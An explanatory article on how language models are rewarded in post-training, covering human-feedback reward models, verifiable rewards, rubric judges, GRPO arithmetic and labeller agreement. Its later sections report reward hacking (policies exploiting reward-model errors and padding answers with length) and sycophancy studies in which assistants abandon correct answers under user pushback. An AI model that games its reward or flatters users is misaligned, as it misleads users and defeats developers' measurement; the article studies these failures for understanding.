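# From human feedback to verifiable rewards to rubrics: how language models are rewarded in post-training, and why the method changed

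## What a reward signal does in language-model training

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pre-train the model, which gives it a general command of language and facts. All training after that is called post-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a procedure gives each one a numerical score, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The scoring procedure is the reward signal.

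Developers have relied mainly on three kinds of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on human comparisons to predict which response people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a checker, a program that marks an answer right or wrong. With rubric rewards, another language model grades the response against a list of weighted criteria.

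### From predicting text to answering well

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pre-trained model from Meta, named George W. Bush, then continued with text about governors, executive orders and the calendar, much like a scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

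Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but the data now consist of requests paired with good responses, and only the response tokens count towards the loss. The model learns to answer requests by imitating the examples token by token, but the examples don't show which of its own attempts are better or worse.

Reinforcement learning adds that information. The model in training is now called the policy, and one output sampled from it for a prompt is a response (many papers say "rollout"). The procedure is a loop:

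1. Draw a batch of prompts.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Score every response with the reward signal.
4. Work out how much better or worse each response scored than its alternatives.
5. Adjust the policy's parameters so that the better responses become more likely and the worse ones less likely, then start again with the updated policy.

In this loop, the policy is given no example answer to imitate, so training can only make its responses more like ones it has already produced. Each update also slightly changes the text that the reward signal has to score, because the policy generates that text itself.

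A developer who moves from one kind of reward to another has to change only the scoring step. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe describes how rewards are assigned as the main difference between RLHF and RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function.

### From scores to updates

A raw score is hard to use by itself because its meaning depends on the prompt. A score of 0.4 may be the best anyone could expect on a hard question but a poor result on an easy one. The algorithm therefore needs the advantage, which is how far a response's score is above or below the score expected for that prompt.

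The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. That network is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek on a mathematical model with 7 billion parameters, replaced it with a comparison inside a group. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy produces G responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response i is

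$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where r is the reward of that response, μ the mean of all G rewards in the group and σ their standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes four responses to one prompt and they score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5. The squared deviations from it are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
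|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.00 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.33 |
| D | 1.0 | +0.5 | +1.67 |

The update makes D more likely, A less likely, and B and C slightly less likely. When the reward covers the whole response, every token in D receives the same +1.67, including any padding or faulty steps. A clipping rule taken from PPO limits how far one batch can change the probability of any token.

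The formula uses only the relative spacing of the rewards within a group. If the four scores had been 0.502, 0.504, 0.504 and 0.510, the advantages would have been the same. A reward signal that scores every response to a prompt too high by the same amount therefore does no harm, but a tiny, meaningless difference between responses can produce as large an update as a big one.

Dividing by the standard deviation also biases training towards prompts on which nearly all responses are right or nearly all wrong, according to Lambert. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a group of eight responses, a single correct response gets an advantage of about +2.65, whereas each of four correct responses gets +1. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, but this gives less weight to a rare success on a hard prompt. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy-optimisation methods, points out that the estimate also depends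 on how the standard deviation is computed. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four, as many statistics packages do, would lower D's advantage from 1.67 to 1.44.

If all four responses instead score 0.4, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. All four advantages are then zero, and the rewards do not change the policy. The same happens if all four responses score 0 or all four score 1. Even a perfectly accurate reward signal is useless for training on a prompt if it gives every response the same score.

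One reason to sample large groups is that small ones often contain no correct response. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time and the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, a group of four will contain no success about 81% of the time, while a group of 64 will contain none about 4% of the time. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question. In that run, accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The rewards in that first GRPO run came from a trained reward model. The algorithm later became closely associated with checkers, but its calculations are the same whatever the source of the rewards.

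### Keeping the policy near its starting point

Before reinforcement learning, the policy already has many abilities that the reward does not measure, and unrestricted training can damage them. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The penalty is based on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's and is zero when the two are identical.

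The trainer estimates the KL divergence by sampling responses from the policy and comparing how probable each one is under the policy and under the reference model. A response adds a lot to the penalty if it is much more probable under the policy, and almost nothing if it is about equally probable under both. Training then aims to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where the developer chooses β. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, while a small one lets it change more to increase the reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives this objective as the typical one for rubric rewards that yield a single number.

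Standard PPO training for language models subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO adds it directly to the loss without changing the advantages. *DeepSeekMath*, which uses GRPO, sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.04. Some developers omit the penalty, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) allows β to be zero. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still included the penalty in 2026.

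The penalty depends only on distance, so it is as large for an improvement as for a deterioration of the same size. It can therefore slow the effects of a bad reward signal but not correct them.

### Judges, proxies and reward hacking

Rubric rewards depend on a judge, a language model that a developer prompts to grade responses. In the usual arrangements Wolfe describes, the judge either picks the better of two responses or scores a single response, say from 1 to 5. In either case, the developer can add a reference answer to help it. A judge follows written instructions, so a developer can change what it grades by editing the prompt, whereas a reward model needs new comparisons and further training.

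Judges also have known biases. They may favor a response because of its position in the prompt, because of its length, or because the same model wrote it, and they grade poorly on questions they could not answer. Wolfe concludes that a judge is an imperfect proxy for human evaluation, although its agreement with people is often high.

The other reward signals are also proxies. A designer wants responses that help the model's users, but a reward model predicts which response a group of paid labellers would have preferred in a controlled setting. A checker that compares final answers can confirm the answer but not the reasoning behind it. A rubric score records which criteria the judge considered met. Each of these signals correlates with what the designer wants over some range of responses, but none is identical to it.

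The proxy score is the score that the policy is trained to increase. The gold score is a more trusted measurement, such as the verdict of experts or of a much stronger judge, that the developer uses only for checking. The gold score also has errors, but it is useful because the policy was not trained to increase it.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy score without achieving what it was meant to measure, or while damaging it. For example, a call centre might pay its staff by the number of calls they finish per hour. At first, this number is a fair guide to who works well. Then some staff find that they can finish more calls by cutting off callers with difficult problems. Calls per hour (the proxy score) rise, while the share of callers whose problem gets solved (the gold score) falls.

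Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. In its popular version, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. In language-model training, both scores typically rise together for a while, then the gold score peaks and declines as the proxy score keeps climbing. Training beyond that peak is overoptimisation. Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy may get very good proxy scores on new prompts, but a higher proxy score no longer means that the policy is closer to the goal.

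The training loop shows why this happens. If D's score of 1.0 among the four responses was a mistake, and a careful expert would have given it 0.3, then its advantage on the expert's scores would have been about −0.30. Its actual advantage of +1.67 instead pushes the policy towards whatever in D caused the error. An error in a response's favour helps put it at the top of its group, so training selects for such errors wherever the policy produces them, even without any intention to cheat.

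### Four questions to put to any reward signal

Someone who has to build a reward signal, or decide whether to trust one, can start from these questions:

1. Which tasks can it score? A number is only available where the procedure applies, and the tasks it covers will get the training. An exact-match checker can mark a sum and has nothing to offer on a letter of condolence.

2. How often is it wrong? The answer requires a comparison with gold scores, and a single error rate is not enough. Crediting bad responses and rejecting good ones have different effects on the policy. It also matters whether the errors are random or lean one way, since random errors partly cancel over many prompts and systematic ones add up. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy with little bias, while preference data from language models have little noise and more bias.

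3. What does each score cost? Reinforcement learning uses up scores at a remarkable rate. One pass over the roughly 144,000 questions in the *DeepSeekMath* training set, at 64 responses each, would take about 9.2 million of them. At a minute apiece, people would need some 77 working years of 2,000 hours. All three methods therefore put a machine in the loop and use people, if at all, to prepare it beforehand.

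4. Does it stay accurate once a policy is trained on it? An error rate measured before training describes the responses that the policy produced at that time. Training moves the policy towards responses that score well, among them the ones that score well by mistake. The test is to keep taking gold scores on fresh responses as training goes on, and to see whether they still rise with the proxy.

The three kinds of reward became prominent one after another, with considerable overlap. Human comparisons came first, between 2017 and 2022. Christiano and colleagues used them in 2017 to train agents on Atari games, researchers applied them to language models from 2019, and OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard recipe in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT made it famous. *Tulu 3* gave verifiable rewards their name in November 2024, although earlier work had already trained models on checked answers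 in mathematics. These rewards became prominent in 2025 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Rubric rewards followed in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic had used a forerunner, Constitutional AI, in 2022, in which a model gave feedback according to written principles, but most of the rubric methods that Shan and Shao tabulate date from 2026.

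## Training a reward model on human comparisons

Researchers first used human comparisons for tasks where they could recognise good performance but could not write a formula for it, such as making a simulated one-legged robot do backflips. Most people can watch two attempts at a backflip and pick the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) turned such choices into a reward. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked one, called them equal or declared them impossible to compare. A neural network learned a reward that predicted these choices, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the robot to increase that reward. The person kept comparing new clips as the robot improved. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

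Training an agent takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. With the reward model, people gave feedback on less than 1% of it. On eight robotics tasks whose true reward the researchers knew, training with 700 human comparisons per task worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

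### From choices to scores

Training needs a numerical reward, but the scores people give can be inconsistent. One person's 6 out of 10 may be another's 8, and a person's standards can drift over an afternoon. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested both formats with error-free simulated feedback. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the true rewards varied widely in scale. Neither format was consistently better on the Atari games, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign.

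To get scores from choices, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score r and assumes that the probability of someone preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The reward model is a network that outputs a score r for a response. The gap between two responses' scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training minimises the average of −log P(chosen response preferred), a loss that is small when the model gives a high probability to the response the person chose.

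Suppose the reward model scores response A at 1.5 and response B at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.731.

| Labeller's choice | Probability the model gave it | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| B | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |

Each update raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's. The last column shows the size of the gradient, which equals the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice. An unexpected choice therefore moves the scores almost three times as much here as an expected one.

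Adding 10 to both scores would not change the table, so the zero point is arbitrary and developers set it by convention. The formula also implies that labellers almost never err when the gap between scores is very large. People do make mistakes on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a labeller chose at random, which keeps the predicted probability below 0.95.

### Summaries first, then requests of all kinds

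In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. They sampled summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the original posters, and collected 64,832 comparisons. Labellers first wrote down what they understood from each of two summaries without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities, and then compared the two summaries. The reward model was a fine-tuned language model with a new output layer that produced a single number. PPO trained the policy to increase that number, minus a KL penalty. Labellers preferred the summaries from this 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training. Some of the improvement came from longer summaries, and correcting for length reduced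 the preference for the models trained on feedback by about 5 percentage points.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the procedure to the requests that OpenAI's customers were sending to its models. The result was InstructGPT. Its training had three stages:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts, some of which the contractors had written themselves.
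2. For about 33,000 prompts, the model produced between four and nine responses, and a labeller ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from these pairs.
3. For about 31,000 prompts without any human labels, the policy wrote responses, the reward model scored them and PPO updated the policy, again with a KL penalty.

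The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. Nine responses give 36 pairs, but a ranking of nine has only 362,880 possible orders, so it contains at most 18.5 bits of information, compared with up to 36 bits for 36 independent comparisons. When the researchers shuffled the pairs as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. They also made the reward model smaller than the largest policy because training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

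Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data wasn't used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. A separate group of labellers, who hadn't produced any training data, had similar preferences. These comparisons measured only which answers people preferred, so they don't show that the small model was more capable overall. PPO training alone made the models worse on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing pre-training updates into the PPO stage recovered most of the loss.

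*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to train on the same comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method, DPO, treats the policy as the reward model. It scores a response as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss with these scores makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The policy does not need to generate new responses during training.

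### How much a comparison tells the trainer

Labellers often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, when random choices would have given 50%. Stiennon and colleagues found 72% agreement among labellers and only 73% among the researchers who had designed the task.

Newer studies show similar rates of agreement, with large differences between tasks. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 samples. In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), annotators who followed written scoring guidelines reached about 80% agreement on pairs of legal answers. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed only 56% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead asked ten people to repeat some of their own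 comparisons after three days.

| Study | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers on summaries | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers on customer requests | 72.6% |
| *TaP* | Annotators on general prompts | nearly 80% |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Annotators on legal answers | about 80% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Annotators on persuasiveness | 56.0% |
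| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same people after three days | 68.0% |

The last figure comes from only 75 comparisons, but it suggests that people sometimes disagree with their own earlier choices as well as with each other. Participants repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

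Published agreement figures also depend on whether they were measured before or after filtering. Several datasets report weighted kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, with partial credit for near misses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) had a kappa of 0.489 on its raw labels. It then kept only the three most similar labels for each pair, which necessarily raises agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports 0.89 for its 40,476 released pairs, many of them labeled by specialists in science, programming or particular languages. Buyers of preference data should ask for the figure from before filtering.

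An agreement rate can be converted into a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose that every pair has a better response, that each labeller finds it with the same probability q, and that their errors are independent. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73$$

which gives q ≈ 0.84. If either response was equally likely to be the better one beforehand, a perfectly reliable verdict would carry one bit of information. A verdict that is right 84% of the time carries

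$$1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q) \approx 0.36 \text{ bits}$$

At that rate, the 64,832 comparisons of summaries contain about 23,000 bits, or roughly three kilobytes, about which responses people prefer.

Stiennon and colleagues provide a partial test of these assumptions. When they took the majority verdict of three labellers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. The same arithmetic predicts 78% if researchers are as accurate as labellers. Errors therefore seem to have been fairly independent in that task, although the test can't detect mistakes that labellers and researchers share. If everyone overrates long summaries, for example, the formula counts that shared bias as accuracy. The pairs also varied in difficulty, with agreement ranging from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 95% on those the researchers had discussed with one another.

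Collecting three labels for every pair is usually a poor use of money. On the same assumptions, the majority of three labels carries about 0.64 bits, while single labels on three different pairs carry 1.09 bits in total. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison, and they found that discarding the labels people were less sure of generally made the reward model worse.

The noise also limits a reward model's measured accuracy. If labellers are right 84% of the time, even a model that always identified the better response would match their choices on only 84% of pairs. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labellers from their training group 72.4% of the time, and those of new labellers 69.6% of the time.

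Performance improves slowly as the number of comparisons grows. In the summarisation work, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the improvement in the trained policy grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as long as the limit on KL divergence is loose enough. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would then increase the improvement by only about 11%.

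### One verdict for a whole response

A comparison is also coarse, because a single choice covers everything in both responses. Suppose someone asks whether to keep bread in the fridge. Response A reads: "No, it goes stale faster there. Freeze what you won't eat soon." Response B is longer and friendlier. It correctly explains that starch recrystallises faster at fridge temperature and recommends a bread bin, but warns that freezing is even worse because staling speeds up as the temperature falls. A labeller who doesn't know that this warning is false picks B as more helpful.

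| Part of the response | Correct? | Effect of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: bread goes stale faster in the fridge | Yes | Lowers the score |
| A: freeze the rest | Yes | Lowers the score |
| B: the explanation of starch | Yes | Raises the score |
| B: use a bread bin | Yes | Raises the score |
| B: freezing is worse | No | Raises the score |

If the reward model had scored A at 0.8 and B at 0.3, those scores implied a 38% chance that B would win. Because B won, training raises B's score and lowers A's, with a gradient of size 0.62 (1 − 0.38) on each. The data don't record whether B won because of its explanation, its tone, its length or the false warning.

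Many comparisons together can separate these causes if labellers notice the errors often enough. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by having people make small edits that improved a summary. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original summary higher 97.2% of the time. The model had thus learned quite fine distinctions from judgments of whole summaries. But the labellers in that project could check each claim against the original post. For the question about bread, labellers would need outside knowledge or time to look it up.

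The same reward model had also learned to favor length, more strongly than the people in the test did. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the new version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists length and fluent but wrong answers among the common sources of error in preference data. Flattery can also win comparisons, and a policy that trains for long enough against the reward model will learn to exploit such weaknesses.

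### Disagreement that is not error

The accuracy calculation assumed that one response in each pair is better, but which one is better often depends on who is asking. One user may want a detailed answer that another finds long-winded, and neither is mistaken.

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't distinguish between labellers who disagree with each other and labellers who each find the choice close. Suppose 73% of labellers choose a detailed answer and 27% a brief one. The best-fitting scores are about 1 point apart, whether every labeller mildly prefers detail and sometimes chooses the brief answer, or 73% of them always want detail and 27% never do. In the second case, training moves the policy towards detailed answers for everyone, including the people who consistently dislike them.

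Such cases are common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two datasets with several labels per pair and found low agreement, with weighted kappas of 0.268 and 0.389. Most of the disagreement came from requests that left the task open and from differing tastes in style, and less came from simple mistakes. Standard methods discard information about this disagreement. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) points out that DPO treats a contested pair exactly like a unanimous one.

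Some labels may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an answer on the spot when they have no settled view, especially on questions about values. In two datasets, they found that the inconsistencies were skewed in particular directions, which conflicts with the assumption that errors are independent. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority judgment about whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, so the choice of whose labels to keep can affect what the policy learns about harm.

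Ouyang and colleagues reported that their labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and that OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and settled the hard cases. The researchers asked labellers to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so labellers could prefer a response under one set of instructions and reject it under the other. The researchers said that no system can match everyone's preferences at once, and suggested training models that could adapt to different groups.

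One partial remedy is to record the fraction of annotators who preferred each response instead of a single winner, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does. This requires at least two labels per pair, whereas most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one. Someone still has to decide what the policy should do when the fraction is close to half.

### Tasks without an answer key, and labels without people

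Despite these weaknesses, comparisons have a major advantage because they need neither an answer key nor a list of criteria for each prompt. Stiennon and colleagues expected their method to work for any task where people can compare samples, and mentioned dialogue, translation and music. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of InstructGPT's prompts, while classification and question answering, which automatic metrics handle more easily, made up about 18%. A reader can say which of two short stories about a bear at the beach is better, even though a program can't check whether either is good. But the method becomes less reliable on long or technical work that few people can assess.

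Human labels also take a lot of work to collect. The summarisation dataset took thousands of hours of labellers' time and a good deal of the researchers' time. Developers therefore often use a model to choose between the responses, as in Constitutional AI. Aouad and colleagues labelled 300,000 pairs with a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of human annotators.

On many tasks, language models' labels match human ones about as well as people match one another. In *TaP*, agreement between people and language models was around 80% and reached 90.33% in one case. *STATe-of-Thoughts* found that a model agreed with the human majority on persuasiveness 72% of the time, while two people agreed 56% of the time. That comparison favors the model, because a majority is less noisy than an individual. In a fairer test, the researchers removed one person from the group and compared both that person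 and the model with the remaining people. In 84.1% of cases, the model agreed with the remaining people at least as often as the removed person did.

Language models also agree with one another more than 90% of the time in *TaP*. The earlier formula would put each model's accuracy at about 95%, but it requires independent errors, and models trained on similar data are likely to make similar mistakes. A labelling model that has learned the false claim about freezing bread would choose response B every time, as would every other copy of it.

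## What happens when a model is optimised against a reward model

A reward model that often mispredicts people's choices can still improve a policy, as one did for InstructGPT, but only until overoptimisation sets in. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured where this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed ground-truth ("gold") scores at many stages of many training runs. Collecting that many human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a second reward model to provide the scores.

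### The gold score rises, then falls

The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It scored pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the researchers always recorded the higher-scoring one as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way, set a tenth aside for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model. The labels had none of the noise of human comparisons, so any gap between the two scores came from the proxy's failure to reproduce the gold model.

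They used two methods of optimisation. One was PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's parameters alone: the policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one to keep. A larger n gives the proxy more influence. The KL divergence from the original policy depends only on n:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The result is in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms.

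With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the original policy's gold score is set to zero, these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The coefficient a controls the initial rise, and b controls the later decline. Their values depend on the method and on the reward model's size and training data. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold at the very start of training.

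With the invented coefficients a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n sampling would give these gold scores:

| Responses sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Ten samples give most of the gain. The gain peaks at d = a/2b, which is 2 here, and at d = 4 the selected responses are no better than the original policy's. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

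Best-of-n sampling overoptimises slowly because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In PPO, each update starts from the policy the last one produced, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. PPO also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain or the same damage. A KL limit that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

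One prompt in the study was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses, as ranked by a small proxy with 12 million parameters, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Scores on single prompts are much more erratic than the averages, and some of the gold model's scores were clearly wrong.

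Larger proxies led to higher gold scores and a smaller b. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance, whatever their size. One pass over 8,000 comparisons improved results, but four passes over 2,000 did not. The gold score of a larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, rose less because it started higher, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

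In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained with a KL penalty had about the same gold score at any given KL divergence as one trained without it. The penalty only made the policy converge sooner, so it affected the gold score much as early stopping would. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to their hyperparameters.

### Selecting for noise

The simplest errors that training can select for are random ones. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z. If X and Z are both normally distributed, the expected gold score of a response with proxy score x̂ is

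$$E[X \mid \hat{X}=\hat{x}] = E[X] + (\hat{x} - E[X] - E[Z])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the means are zero, the gold variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.5, the fraction is 1/1.5, or two thirds. A response with a proxy score of 1.5 then has an expected gold score of 1, one with a proxy score of 3 has 2, and one with 6 has 4. The shortfall grows from 0.5 to 2, but the expected gold score keeps rising. With more noise, it rises more slowly but still doesn't fall.

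Noise of this kind can't explain the fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues observed. Either the noise has some other distribution, or the relation between proxy and gold scores changes as the policy changes. They expected the second cause to matter more. For example, in the comparisons a reward model learns from, longer answers may be better because they are more complete. The reward model learns to score length highly, and the policy then writes answers longer than any in those comparisons, and the extra length no longer improves them.

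### Longer answers

Response length mattered a great deal in practice. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by votes on Stack Exchange, and RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both the better and the worse reply. They grouped responses by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band, where any gain has little to do with length.

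They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models acting as annotators compared the policies trained with each reward against the model before PPO.

| Dataset | Mean tokens before and after standard PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
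| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward on all three. A preference for long answers among the annotators may explain part of this result, but not all of it. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. Picking the longest of eight responses from the original model won 48%, even though those responses were longer, at 141 tokens on average.

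The KL penalty seems to have made the difference, because without it the length-only win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by adding detail. In these experiments the penalty did more than stop training early, which is a good reason not to extend Gao and colleagues' result to every setting.

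The bias towards length came mainly from the reward models. The WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, yet it predicted only 61.5% of held-out preferences. Balancing the training pairs by length reduced the correlation to −0.13 but also reduced accuracy to 52.6%, little better than guessing. Changes to PPO also had drawbacks. Tripling the KL coefficient cut WebGPT answers from 230 to 120 tokens, but the annotators preferred them to standard PPO's answers only 45% of the time. Subtracting a length penalty stopped the reward from improving on two of the three datasets.

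### Agreement with the user

Another shortcut is to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave more positive feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

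The researchers looked for the cause in 15,000 human comparisons from an Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 described each pair of responses using 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed the chance that people preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points. People also rewarded truthfulness.

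The researchers then tested the reward model used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It gave a higher score to a persuasive response that agreed with the misconception than to a plain correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each agreeing response from 4,096 attempts. Crowd-workers without internet access also preferred the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

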